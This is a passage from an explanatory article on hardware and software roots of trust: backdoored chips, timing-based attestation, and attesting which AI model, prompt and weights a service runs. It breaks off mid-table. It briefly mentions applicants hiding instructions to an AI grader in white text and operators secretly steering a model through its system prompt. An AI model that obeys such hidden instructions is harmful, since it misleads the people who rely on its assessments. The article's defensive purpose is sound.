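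In the chat log *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026), NixOS developers listed what remained: the hardware and its firmware, a running Linux kernel, a program to carry out the build instructions, and the tiny seed. Support for other processors is less advanced. In a forum thread also called *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, contributors described their work on Arm and RISC-V as exploratory. In June 2026, a developer in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) was still adapting the method to Arm computers that cannot run 32-bit programs.

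An auditor can apply these methods to firmware only if the maker publishes the source code. Intel and AMD have published some of their confidential-computing firmware, but not their microcode. Shen and Qin note that AMD also does not publicly document how it protects the root seed behind its attestation keys, and they had to reverse-engineer that protection to find its flaw.

### Why a published chip design is not enough

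Engineers write a chip's design as source code too. Software translates it into logic gates and then into a *layout*, a map of the transistors and wires. A factory called a foundry makes the chip from the layout. An attacker could change the design at any of these stages, and a corrupted design tool could insert a backdoor much as Thompson's compiler did.

An auditor who rebuilds a program can compare two files, but a physical chip has no hash to compare. A chip's report on itself is no more useful than one from an infected operating system. Wheeler believes that double-compiling could in principle work for hardware, but that it needs a practical test of whether two chips are equal. He also sees a legal obstacle, because chip designers license many ready-made circuits from other companies, whose terms often forbid the designers and the foundry from finding out what is inside.

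### OpenTitan and Caliptra

OpenTitan is a hardware root of trust with a public design, developed by Google and partners and maintained by the non-profit lowRISC. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks on sale contained the first such chip, made by Nuvoton. Google expected to deploy it in its data centres later that year. The chip can check start-up code with SLH-DSA, a hash-based post-quantum signature method. A buyer can also take ownership of the chip and decide when to update it, without another company having to sign each update.

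According to lowRISC, anyone who builds an OpenTitan chip must combine the open design with parts that belong to chip makers and foundries and are usually closed.

| Part | Is its design public? |
|---|---|
| Processor core, cryptographic circuits and start-up code | Yes |
| Controller for the one-time-programmable memory | Yes |
| The one-time-programmable memory itself | Usually not |
| Analogue circuits, including clocks, voltage regulators, the source of randomness and tamper sensors | Usually not |
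| The foundry's memory and power circuits | Usually not |
| The chip maker's own software | Usually not |

OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* describes what the analogue circuits should do and how they connect to the rest of the chip, but it doesn't show an outsider how a particular maker built them. This matters because a secretly predictable source of randomness could let an attacker guess the chip's keys even if every published line of the design were correct.

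The open parts still let outsiders find mistakes like AMD's failure to write-protect its fuses. Outsiders can also test the finished chip. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, describes how researchers exposed the silicon by etching and milling the package, then tried to extract keys from physical signals and to cause errors with a laser. The work led to several hardening measures, according to the institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*. The test programs are public, so other laboratories can repeat the experiments. These tests assess how well the chip resists attack but do not establish that its circuits match the published design.

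AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust inside a data-centre processor. It reuses some of OpenTitan's circuits. A customer can read Caliptra's design but still depends on the processor's maker for everything around it, including the connections that bring it measurements.

### How small a hardware backdoor can be

Testing a chip's behaviour is unlikely to expose a backdoor that only a rare event activates. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

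In 2016 Kaiyuan Yang, Matthew Hicks and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a processor with a backdoor called A2 that needed only one extra gate. The backdoor stores a little electric charge each time a nearby wire switches. In normal use the charge leaks away, but an attacker's program can switch the wire fast enough for the charge to build up. The backdoor then gives the program the operating system's privileges. Ordinary design checks treat signals as ones and zeros, so they do not model the gradual build-up of charge. Wheeler cites a report that a single employee at a chip factory could plant such a backdoor.

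A backdoor may not need extra parts. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed how a foundry could weaken a random number generator based on Intel's design by changing a few transistors' *doping*, the impurities that determine how they conduct. The wiring would look the same under an optical microscope and the generator would still pass its built-in test, but an attacker could predict its output. An auditor of an OpenTitan chip would have particular reason to worry about such a change, because the chip's source of randomness is usually closed.

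### Looking inside the chip

Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so a camera can photograph a suitably packaged chip from behind while it is still on its circuit board. The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang demonstrated this in 2023 with infrared lamps and an inexpensive camera. The method doesn't damage the chip, so owners could inspect the one they use. But the light's wavelength limits the image to details of roughly a thousandth of a millimetre, which is fine enough to reveal an unexpected block of memory but too coarse to reveal one extra gate like A2's.

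An electron microscope can show much finer detail. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues tested one on four chips made with 28- to 90-nanometre processes. One group made 40 small changes to the layout files, so they no longer matched the chips. The other group photographed the chips and used software to look for the differences.

They found 37 of the 40. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, and today's leading processors have much finer features. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million logic cells, which is a low rate but leaves an expert with many images to examine. The method destroys the chip, and it requires a specialist laboratory and the chip's layout file, which makers rarely give to customers.

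This inspection destroys the chip, so a buyer has to test samples and hope that the rest are the same. Sampling works well against a foundry that alters every chip, but badly against someone who alters only the few meant for one customer. If one chip in 1,000 has a backdoor and the inspection detects 92.5% of backdoors, as it did in the experiment, a buyer who inspects 100 chips has only about a 9% chance of finding a backdoor.

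X-rays may eventually show a chip in fine detail without damaging it. Wheeler points to a technique developed by Swiss and American researchers that could potentially map an entire chip this way. They used a particle accelerator to produce the X-rays, so few buyers could repeat the test.

### Combining anchors from different makers

If customers cannot check one chip thoroughly, they can require two chips from different makers to agree. Wheeler makes a similar argument for double-compiling, where an attacker has to subvert two compilers instead of one.

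Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker can make a given anchor approve a bad machine, and a 1% chance that the anchor wrongly rejects a good one. If the anchors fail independently, the verifier's rule gives these results:

| Rule | Bad machines accepted, per 10,000 | Good machines rejected, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One anchor | 100 | 100 |
| Two anchors, and both must approve | 1 | 199 |
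| Two anchors, and either may approve | 199 | 1 |
| Three anchors, and two must approve | 3 | 3 |

A second anchor makes an attack harder only if the verifier requires both. If either is enough, the attacker can target the weaker one. But requiring both locks out more uncompromised machines, for example after a faulty update to one anchor.

Independence matters even more. Suppose that, in addition to these separate failures, there is a 0.5% chance of a shared flaw that defeats every anchor at once. If *s* is the chance of the shared flaw and *p* is each anchor's own chance of failure, then two anchors that must both approve fail together with probability:

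s + (1 − s)·p² = 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051

That is 51 cases in 10,000, and the shared flaw accounts for 50 of them. Adding a third anchor only reduces the total from 51 to 50, while halving the chance of a shared flaw reduces it to 26.

Chips from different brands can share flaws. The TPM flaws that became public in August 2026 came from reference code that many companies use. OpenTitan and Caliptra have circuits in common, and two makers may use the same foundry or signature algorithm. People who work separately also make similar mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write separate versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have by chance.

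Two anchors may also depend on the same false information. If malware in a PC's start-up code reports the digest of a clean BIOS, as the "tick" did, a second TPM from another maker will sign the same false digest. The second anchor needs its own way to examine the firmware. Project Cerberus, which TianoCore gives as an example of a platform root of trust, is a design for a separate component that does its own check of the platform's firmware.

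Anchors that attest to different parts of a machine do not provide this protection either. A customer who sends data to an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU needs both companies' evidence to be true, and neither anchor is a backup for the other. If each has an independent 1% chance of failing, at least one fails in 199 of 10,000 cases.

The 0.5% in the example is invented, and a buyer can't practically measure the real figure for two products. But the buyer can ask the makers whether the products share a foundry, reference code or licensed circuits, and whether each anchor takes its own measurements.

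## Can trust be started without a secret in the hardware?

An anchor that signs reports needs a private key, so the verifier has to trust whoever put that key into the chip. *Software-based attestation* uses no key. The verifier gives the machine a calculation that depends on the contents of its memory, and times the answer. Altered software can still produce the right answer, but only with extra work that makes it late. The designers write this calculation themselves, so they can make its running time predictable, unlike TPM signing, which is too slow and irregular for timing to expose relayed quotes.

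### Timing a checksum

Arvind Seshadri and colleagues published an early system of this kind, SWATT, in 2004. They designed it for embedded devices, the small computers inside appliances and sensors. It works as follows:

1. The verifier sends a random challenge and starts a clock.
2. The device feeds the challenge into a generator that produces a long, random-looking sequence of memory addresses.
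3. A short loop reads each address in turn and mixes what it finds into a running checksum.
4. The device returns the checksum. The verifier knows what the memory should contain, so it can calculate the same checksum, and it accepts the answer only if it is both correct and on time.

Suppose malware has overwritten address 500 and kept the original contents at address 900. To get the right checksum, it has to read address 900 whenever the loop is meant to read address 500. It cannot predict when that will happen, so it has to check the address before every read. Hiding a single altered word therefore adds at least one instruction to every pass through the loop.

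Random reads can miss an address, so the loop has to make more reads than there are words in memory. For a memory of *n* words, *c*·*n*·ln *n* reads miss at least one word with probability at most *n*^(1−*c*). With 1,000 words and *c* = 2, the loop makes about 13,800 reads, and the chance that it misses a word is at most 1 in 1,000.

The verifier can detect the extra work only if it takes longer than the normal variation in network delay. In a toy example, an honest pass takes 10 units of time, hiding adds 1 unit, and the network adds from 0 to 50 units to the whole exchange.

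| Passes | Honest answer arrives after | Cheating answer arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200–250 | 220–270 |
| 50 | 500–550 | 550–600 |
| 100 | 1,000–1,050 | 1,100–1,150 |

After 20 passes, an answer that takes 230 units could be either. After 100 passes, the verifier can set its limit at 1,050 and always tell them apart. In general, let *h* be the honest time per pass, *o* the overhead of hiding and *J* the largest network delay. The verifier accepts answers that take up to *nh* + *J*, and it catches every cheat if:

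n(h + o) > nh + J, which means n > J / o

In the example, *n* has to be more than 50.

### How Pioneer makes hiding slow

Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, in *Pioneer* (2005), adapted the idea to a PC with an Intel Pentium 4 Xeon processor. Pioneer's timed checksum covers only its own code, called the verification function, which is small enough to fit in the processor's cache. The steps are:

1. A trusted computer notes the time and sends a nonce.
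2. The verification function turns off ordinary interrupts, the signals that make a processor switch to other code. It then calculates a checksum over itself, starting from the nonce.
3. It returns the checksum, and the trusted computer rejects an answer that is wrong or late.
4. The verification function hashes the program that the user wants to run, returns the hash and starts the program.

This is a dynamic root of trust, like the one that AMD's skinit instruction creates, but without the special instruction.

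The fastest attack on Pioneer that its designers identified runs an altered verification function while calculating the checksum over a clean copy stored elsewhere. The processor can add the distance between the two copies to each address without taking extra time, but the instruction that does so is at least one byte longer. Pioneer uses this extra byte to expose the attack by building its loop from four blocks of exactly 128 bytes. The current checksum determines which block runs next and where in the block it starts. The longer instruction doesn't fit in these blocks, so the attacker has to spread them out in memory. The addresses of the jumps also go into the checksum, so the attacker must convert each address before the jump and convert it back afterwards, which takes two extra instructions per pass.

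An attacker could also let the checksum run correctly to the end and then regain control through an interrupt that software cannot turn off. When such an interrupt arrives, the processor saves its state in an area of memory called the stack. Pioneer keeps part of the checksum there, so the saved state overwrites it and makes the result wrong.

The two extra instructions cost only 0.6 processor cycles per pass, because the processor executes several instructions at once. Seshadri and colleagues compared this with an ideal attacker who has no network delay and has already loaded the code into the cache, which saves *a* = 0.2516 milliseconds in total. With a clock speed of *c* = 2.8 billion cycles a second, their condition is:

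n > c·a / o = 2.8 billion × 0.0002516 / 0.6 ≈ 1.17 million passes

They rounded this up to 1.25 million and doubled it to allow for variation in the network. In two-hour tests at two places on a local network, every cheating answer was late. At one place, 5 of the 60 honest answers were also late, which the team blamed on a poor estimate of the network delay.

### What the verifier has to assume

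In the toy example, an attacker who finds a way to do an honest pass in 9 units can hide and still finish in 10, so no number of passes will reveal it. Pioneer is therefore secure only if nobody can write a faster version of its loop, and Seshadri and colleagues called proving this an open problem. They had arranged the instructions partly by trial and error, because Intel did not publish how the processor splits instructions into smaller steps. In some places they could add no-op instructions without slowing the loop, so an attacker might be able to add their own instructions there.

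A faster machine has the same effect as faster code. The verifier must know the processor model, its clock speed and the speed of its memory, and the owner must not have sped up the processor. The machine must also be unable to send the challenge to a faster computer. The team suggested connecting the machine directly to the verifier by cable, or configuring the local network so that the machine can reach only the verifier.

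Pioneer's designers also assumed that no system management interrupt would start the BIOS's privileged code, because these interrupts do not save the processor's state on the stack. They excluded malicious firmware in network cards and disk controllers too. They argued that a hypervisor would slow the checksum noticeably, but a blog post, *Pioneer and Virtualization* (2005), claimed that VMware's product proved Pioneer was vulnerable.

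These conditions recur in later designs. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, lists the assumptions that software-based schemes share: the device gets no outside help, and nobody can optimise the checksum code further or split the work among several processors. The verifier can be at most one network hop away.

### The attacks of 2009

In *On the Difficulty of Software-Based Attestation of Embedded Devices*, Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) demonstrated attacks on ordinary wireless sensors and described two general methods.

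One is a *return-oriented rootkit*. Return-oriented code uses a list of addresses in data memory to run fragments of the legitimate program in a chosen order, so it adds no instructions of its own. A rootkit can remove its own code from program memory before the check and use these fragments to restore it afterwards, so a checksum that covers only program memory doesn't detect it.

The other attack is compression, which works against schemes that rely on leaving malware no free space. If the original program fills 100 kilobytes and the attacker can compress it to 80, malware can use the other 20. The malware then decompresses each piece of the original program when the checksum needs it. Decompression takes time, so the attack works best against schemes without a tight time limit.

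Castelluccia and colleagues also broke SWATT and schemes based on ICE, another self-checking method, and argued that both would be hard to fix. Adrian Perrig and Leendert van Doorn, two of the designers of SWATT and Pioneer, published a refutation in 2010. A later paper by Gligor and Woo cites it to support the point that some useful applications do not need *control-flow integrity*, a guarantee that the device runs its instructions in the intended order. This narrower claim for software-based attestation is enough for someone who only wants to find altered code in a device's memory, but someone who needs to know what the device will run next still needs control-flow integrity.

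### A checksum with a proved minimum cost

Gligor and Woo (2019), in *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally*, replaced the hand-tuned checksum with a calculation for which they could prove the minimum time and memory needed. They wanted to show that a machine's memory and registers, including those in its network card and other controllers, contain exactly what the verifier chose.

The verifier needs a calculation for which the honest program already matches the proved lower bound. Suppose mathematicians could prove only that no program completes the toy pass in under 6 units, while the best known program takes 10. A time limit of 6 would reject every honest machine, but with a limit of 10, an undiscovered program could finish in 8 and use the remaining 2 units to hide malware. The bound has to cover memory as well as time, since a program that needs less memory leaves room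 for malware.

Their calculation is a *randomised polynomial*. The memory words *v*₀ to *v*_d determine its coefficients, after the device masks each word with a number derived from the verifier's random challenge:

H(v) = Σ (vᵢ ⊕ sᵢ)·xⁱ mod p, where sᵢ = Σ rⱼ·(i + 1)ʲ mod p

The first sum runs over all the memory words, and the second over *k* random numbers, *r*₀ to *r*_(k−1). The verifier also chooses *x* at random, and *p* is a prime. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing a 1 wherever they differ, so 12 ⊕ 8 = 4 (in binary, 1100 ⊕ 1000 = 0100).

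In a toy example, the memory holds 12, 45 and 9, and *p* is 97. The verifier sends *r*₀ = 3, *r*₁ = 5 and *x* = 10. The masks are 8, 13 and 18, and the masked words are 4, 32 and 27, so the device has to evaluate 27*x*² + 32*x* + 4. The efficient method, *Horner's rule*, starts with the highest coefficient, then repeatedly multiplies by *x* and adds the next one:

27·10 + 32 = 302, which leaves 11; then 11·10 + 4 = 114, which leaves 17

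If malware had changed the 45 to 46, the result would be 47.

Gligor and Woo proved their bounds for a mathematical model of a processor with fixed-length words and a realistic instruction set, in which each instruction takes one unit of time. The honest program needs *k* + 22 words of storage and (6*k* − 4)·6*d* units of time. With *k* = 16, it needs 38 words of storage in total and 552 units of time for each memory word. An attacker who uses less of either gets the right answer with probability at most 3/*p*.

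The proof has to cover every possible shortcut, including programs that the attacker writes after seeing the challenge. It relies on the fact that any calculation on whole numbers below a prime can be written as a polynomial. A shortcut is therefore another polynomial, and two different polynomials rarely agree on randomly chosen values. This is true however much computing power the attacker has, even with a quantum computer.

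To use the result, the verifier tells the machine's start-up code to fill the memory with chosen programs and constants. This start-up code may be malicious. The *k* random numbers then fill all the processor's general-purpose registers, so malware cannot use those registers either. The polynomial also covers the registers that show whether interrupts are off, so a machine that skipped the instruction to turn off interrupts gives the wrong answer.

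The verifier has to test the processor and all the controllers at the same time. Otherwise a network card that had not been tested yet could reinfect memory that had already passed, or a fast device could do part of a slower one's calculation. For 16 devices with 64-bit words, the probability that malware survives one round is below 1 in 2⁵⁵. An ordinary hash then covers the few bits of each word that the polynomial leaves out.

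### What "unconditional" leaves to trust

Gligor and Woo call the result unconditional because it needs no secrets, no trusted hardware module and no limit on the attacker's computing power. It still needs truly random numbers and a complete, correct specification of the processor, chipset and controllers. A hidden change to the chip would make that specification wrong.

The verifier must be a trusted device connected directly to the machine. The connection can't pass through an untested controller, and its delay must be short and steady enough to reveal any contact with an outside helper. Gligor and Woo suggest attaching the verifier to the main system bus, much like Intel's and AMD's built-in security processors but without their flaws. This puts trusted hardware back into the design, although it stores no key and the user can choose who makes it. McCune and colleagues found no better reason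 to trust their USB fob than certification. Gligor argues in Research Features that the verifier can be simple and can be proved trustworthy without relying on other unverified components.

### From the proof to a circuit board

Gligor and Woo timed the calculation on a small computer with a 1-gigahertz Arm processor and 512 megabytes of memory. With *k* = 64, a polynomial of degree 10 million took 54.6 seconds, which scales to close to 700 seconds for the whole memory. Pioneer's checksum had taken between 745 and 768 seconds on the same hardware. That spread is a weakness, because if the time limit allows for the slowest honest run, a cheating program that matches the fastest one has 23 seconds to spare. Much of this kind of variation comes from the cache, so Gligor and Woo have the machine clear or disable it first. Disabling it made the calculation 53 times slower. These measurements showed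 that the calculation is practical, but did not test whether it catches malware.

Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TrustCheckpoints*, describe what they call the first working implementation of the theory. They used a RockPro64, an inexpensive Arm board, and timed its responses with a separate microcontroller. Their program scans the 192 kilobytes of memory on the processor chip 500 times, in random order, which takes about 9.6 seconds. They simulated the smallest possible malware, which moved one word out of the checked memory and back during each scan.

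| What ran, 50 times each | Extra time over 500 scans |
|---|---|
| Malware that uses main memory | About 4,000 microseconds |
| Malware that uses faster input/output memory | About 1,000 microseconds |

An extra 1,000 microseconds over 500 scans is only 2 microseconds per scan, less than the variation in the timing link, so a single scan would not have revealed it. The total delay was more than five times the clean runs' standard deviation of 185 microseconds.

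Doku and Dinda tried three statistical rules for spotting late answers. None missed an attack, and only one raised false alarms, on 9% of clean runs. They seem to have set the limits using the same clean runs they tested them on, so the error rates on another board could be higher. It is also odd that one of the other two rules raised no false alarms, because it flags the most extreme 5% of clean times and should have raised a few.

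A single scan of the board's full 4 gigabytes took about 28 minutes. The suggested method for regular use is to check the small memory first and then run a program from it that hashes the rest.

The experiment does not confirm the proved bound. Doku and Dinda set their time limit by measuring a clean board, so a late answer shows that a board is slower than a clean one. To rule out a cheating program that runs faster, the limit would have to match the shortest time any program could take to answer on that chip. They argue that their code performs the fewest possible operations, but the theorem is about an abstract processor, and their program must also generate the random order of its reads.

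### Why devices still carry keys

The 2009 attacks helped move research towards small hardware anchors. Two of the attackers, Aurélien Francillon and Daniele Perito, helped design one of the best known, SMART. *SMART* (Eldefrawy, Francillon and colleagues, 2012) says that earlier software-based techniques lacked concrete security guarantees, and that security coprocessors cost too much for simple devices. The design adds only a little hardware: attestation code in read-only memory, and a key that only this code can read. *Remote Attestation via Self-Measurement* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik) says that such hybrids of hardware and software became the usual compromise for low-end devices. *Remote Attestation* notes that researchers generally assume a device arrives with a key it shares with the verifier.

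The main reason is that a delay of a few milliseconds on the internet would hide the extra work that a timing test looks for, whereas a signature remains valid however long it takes to arrive. A timing test also can't tell two machines of the same model apart, so the verifier has to know which one it is connected to, and a cloud customer can't arrange that. Even a local test requires the machine to stop all other work. Gligor and Woo acknowledge that theirs runs only before start-up, while a machine with a key can attest repeatedly afterwards.

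Some researchers have therefore looked for uses in which the verifier is already nearby. *SCAtt-man* (Surminski, Niesler and colleagues, 2023) lets a user's phone check the software on a smart speaker through sound.

Timing is also useful after a key has leaked. Doku and Dinda point out that someone who has all of a device's secrets can sign whatever the genuine device would, so no signature can show whether the malware has gone. An owner with the device on a workbench could check by timing its responses. PCs are harder to test this way because firmware that outsiders cannot inspect handles their system management interrupts. Doku and Dinda recommend open designs for all the hardware used in the test, since a hidden circuit that altered the clock could make a late answer appear on time.

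## What can attestation establish about an AI system?

A timing test and a signed quote are both meant to establish what a machine's memory contains. On a server that runs an AI model, much of that memory holds the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that are set during training and largely determine its answers. Two services can run identical software with different weights, so measuring the software alone isn't enough to identify the model.

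### What a signed report can cover

The weights are one of several parts that affect an answer or the user's privacy:

| Part | A change that nobody would notice without a measurement |
|---|---|
| Weights | The operator substitutes a smaller, cheaper model |
| Inference code, the program that runs the model | A new version keeps copies of users' requests |
| System prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model | The operator tells the model to recommend its own products |
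| Machine | The host runs the model in memory that it can read |
| Request and answer | Someone edits the answer after the model has produced it |

A model's weights are usually too large to include in the image that a processor measures at launch. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a small program inside the enclave that receives the weights after launch, hashes them and puts the hash in the free field of the enclave's report. A verifier can rely on that hash because the launch measurement identifies the program that calculated it.

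A report from when the service started does not cover any particular answer. To cover one, the enclave can generate a signing key, put the public half in its report, and sign a record each time the model responds:

record = Sign(H(weights), H(system prompt), H(request), H(answer), time)

A verifier uses the chip maker's certificate to check the report, the report to check the key, and the key to check the record. Running the model again is a poor substitute, because its output is usually partly random and the same request may produce a different answer.

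The hash identifies the weights without revealing them. This suits developers who want to keep a model secret, but if nobody has examined the weights, a user can only use the hash to tell whether the model has changed.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. In the original 2024 design, Apple makes the server chips, writes the software and runs the data centres, so outsiders have to trust Apple for most of the system. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a public transparency log where Apple records the measurements of all its server code, so that researchers can check which software the servers run. A phone encrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurements match a logged release. If Apple wanted to run a version that kept users' emails, it would have to log that version and publish the software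 within 90 days.

Apple also photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks when servers reach the data centre. An independent relay hides the user's network address, so an attacker who had compromised one server could not easily steer a particular person's requests to it.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers outsiders tools for verifying the log, downloading each release and running it in a virtual machine on a Mac, along with source code for some security components. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a researcher used this environment to find a serious flaw in the software that sets up the servers, and received $150,000 for it. A server running the flawed version would still have correctly attested which version it was running.

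The published source code for Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is not enough to establish what the servers do. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) point out that Apple publishes only part of the code and that outsiders cannot reproduce the builds. They also found that the live service differed from the code in how it handled the tokens each request carries to show that the device may use PCC. The code checks the signature on one of these tokens, but the servers accepted that token without a valid signature. This did not allow unauthorised access, because the servers still required a second, valid token.

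Researchers also get only demonstration models, not the production model. Dittmar and colleagues therefore tested the production model from outside with MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice questions. Using the method Apple described in 2024, they got noticeably lower scores than Apple had published. They suspected that different settings explained most of the gap, but could not rule out that Apple had published scores for a slightly different model. A signed link between the published scores and the weights in use would have let them check.

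In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel TDX, Google's Titan security chip and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that a tamper-evident ledger lists all the Google hardware in the service. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. InfoQ (2026) concludes that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would not break the chain of trust. This improves on ordinary GPU attestation, where Chuang and colleagues needed only a forged Intel quote to pass off another computer's GPU report as their own. The protection still depends on the vendors not sharing a flaw, and Apple still decides which software its devices accept. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer and publish an updated security guide later in the year.

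### Meta's Private Processing and NVIDIA's GPUs

Meta's Private Processing, which can summarise a WhatsApp user's unread messages, runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), the phone requires AMD's attestation report and proof that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has logged the digests of the software, the model and the system prompt. The log also includes the identities of authorised servers, which should make it harder to divert a connection to a genuine AMD machine elsewhere.

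Meta releases the programs to eligible researchers but keeps the weights and system prompts private. The phone can refuse a model or prompt that Meta has not logged, but no outsider can read the prompt. If Meta logged a prompt with an instruction to leave certain topics out of summaries, every check would still pass.

| | Apple's PCC | Meta's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Server programs | Anyone can download them | Eligible researchers can get them |
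| Production weights | Private | Private, with a digest in the log |
| Transparency log | Outsiders can detect a removed entry | Users rely on Cloudflare to keep it honestly |

The companies differ in the last row because Meta's log lacks a *Merkle tree*, a structure of linked hashes that outsiders can use to confirm that nobody has removed or changed an entry.

The Trail of Bits audit that missed the relay attack did find that Meta's attestation left out important parts. Two of its high-severity findings were that the software running the models did not verify the GPU's attestation and that outsiders could not reproduce the virtual machine images. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) adds that the server's reports had contained no nonce from the phone. Meta now says that the virtual machine shuts down if the GPU's measurements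 differ from NVIDIA's reference values, and that the phone rejects a report without its own nonce. Researchers can inspect the released programs and run them in conditions close to the real service, but this is not the same as rebuilding them from source.

The GPU's report covers its firmware and configuration, not the weights in its memory. An operator who offers "confidential" inference on NVIDIA hardware has therefore not proved which model is running unless the measured software in the virtual machine also hashes the weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) cites a Microsoft service that does more, publishing a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt.

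Meta acknowledges that the GPU's memory is not encrypted. The links between GPUs, which carry data when a model is too large for one GPU, are also unencrypted on NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Meta relies partly on the speed of these links and on the lack of commercial equipment to tap them. This is a weak reason for confidence, because memory interposers also seemed impractical until researchers built them cheaply.

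With both Apple and Meta, the user gets assurance from their own encrypted connection. To show someone else later what the model answered, the user needs something more, like the signed record described above.

### Testing a model inside an enclave

When a developer publishes a test score, a customer can't tell whether the developer ran the test properly or whether the tested model is the one on sale. An outside auditor could run the test, but the developer may not want to hand over the weights, and the auditor may not want to hand over the questions, because the developer could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* puts both in an enclave that neither side can read:

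1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. The enclave starts, generates a key pair and attests to the public key. The developer and the auditor check this report, then encrypt the weights and the test to that key.
3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model nor the test program can interfere with the measurements.
4. It signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the weights, the test program and the questions, and publishes it in a transparency log.
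5. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave loads the weights and stops if their hash differs from the one in the statement. Each answer comes with a signed record that links it to the request, the model and the score.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. A *token* in the table is a word or part of a word.

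| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and 2.2 times as much as the same number of cores without an enclave, mainly because the team had to rent a larger machine. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the cores without an enclave to the GPU, so it leaves out the cost of the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about five times on a GPU that supports confidential computing, but they had not built that version.

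Fitting the weights into the enclave also required compressing them, which changes their hash. The protocol therefore compresses the original model inside an enclave, which signs a statement linking the two hashes. This proves that the smaller model came from the original, but not that it behaves the same way. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. A customer who uses the full model can't assume that the smaller model's score applies to it.

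Everyone in this arrangement has to trust Amazon, which makes the enclave hardware and runs the data centre. Repeating the test on hardware from several makers would let customers choose which maker to trust about the score. It would also put the weights and the questions at greater risk, since a flaw in any one design could expose them.

Bicakci applies the idea to decisions about individual people. Suppose a public agency uses an AI model to help score applications for research grants. It wants to keep its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them, but a rejected applicant may suspect that the agency used the wrong rules or cut pages from the proposal. In Bicakci's design, the enclave signs a record containing hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text, the full input and the output, together with measurements of the model and the rules. An appeals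 board can compare these with the file the applicant submitted and the rules the agency committed to in advance.

The clean-up is meant to remove instructions to the model that an applicant might hide in a document, for example in white text on a white page. It happens outside the enclave, so an auditor has to repeat it to confirm that the agency removed nothing legitimate. Bicakci proposes a design but does not report its overheads, and recommends that agencies measure them on their own systems.

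The signed record shows that the agency applied its declared rules, but Bicakci states that those rules may be bad and the model biased. The record also does not show how many times the agency ran the model. Because the model's answers vary between runs, an official who controls the host could run an application five times and keep only the lowest score, unless the design includes a run counter that the host cannot reset.

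### Verifying AI agreements and chip locations

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way for governments that agree to limit AI training to check one another's compliance without seeing one another's models. Firmware on AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory, in a form that inspectors could retrieve later. The developer would keep records of each training run and use them to prove how it had produced those weights, so that inspectors could tell whether the run had broken the agreed rules. Shavit presented this proof as an unsolved technical problem. The scheme also requires governments to track the supply of chips, because it cannot detect training on chips that inspectors don't know about, and it depends on owners being unable to alter the firmware in chips that they hold for years.

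Checking a chip's location is simpler. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed in 2024 that a trusted server send the chip a nonce and time its signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer that takes *t* milliseconds gives a maximum distance:

d ≤ 300·t / 2 kilometres

If a chip answers a server's challenge in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Relaying the challenge to a more distant chip can defeat ordinary attestation, but it does not help a smuggler here because it only adds delay. A smuggler who extracted the chip's key, however, could have an accomplice near the server answer while the chip was in another country. A late answer does not prove that the chip is far away, since the connection may just be slow. The chip's location also does not show who is using it over the internet.

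In May 2025, US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on advanced AI chips for export. In December 2025, Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays.

### An adviser that another adviser recommended

Suppose a water company has an automated system that decides which pipes to replace, on the advice of an AI model, B. The company chose B because an earlier adviser, A, had assessed B and recommended it. It had relied on A because engineers had tested A. With the methods above, the company could hold three signed records:

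| Record | What it links |
|---|---|
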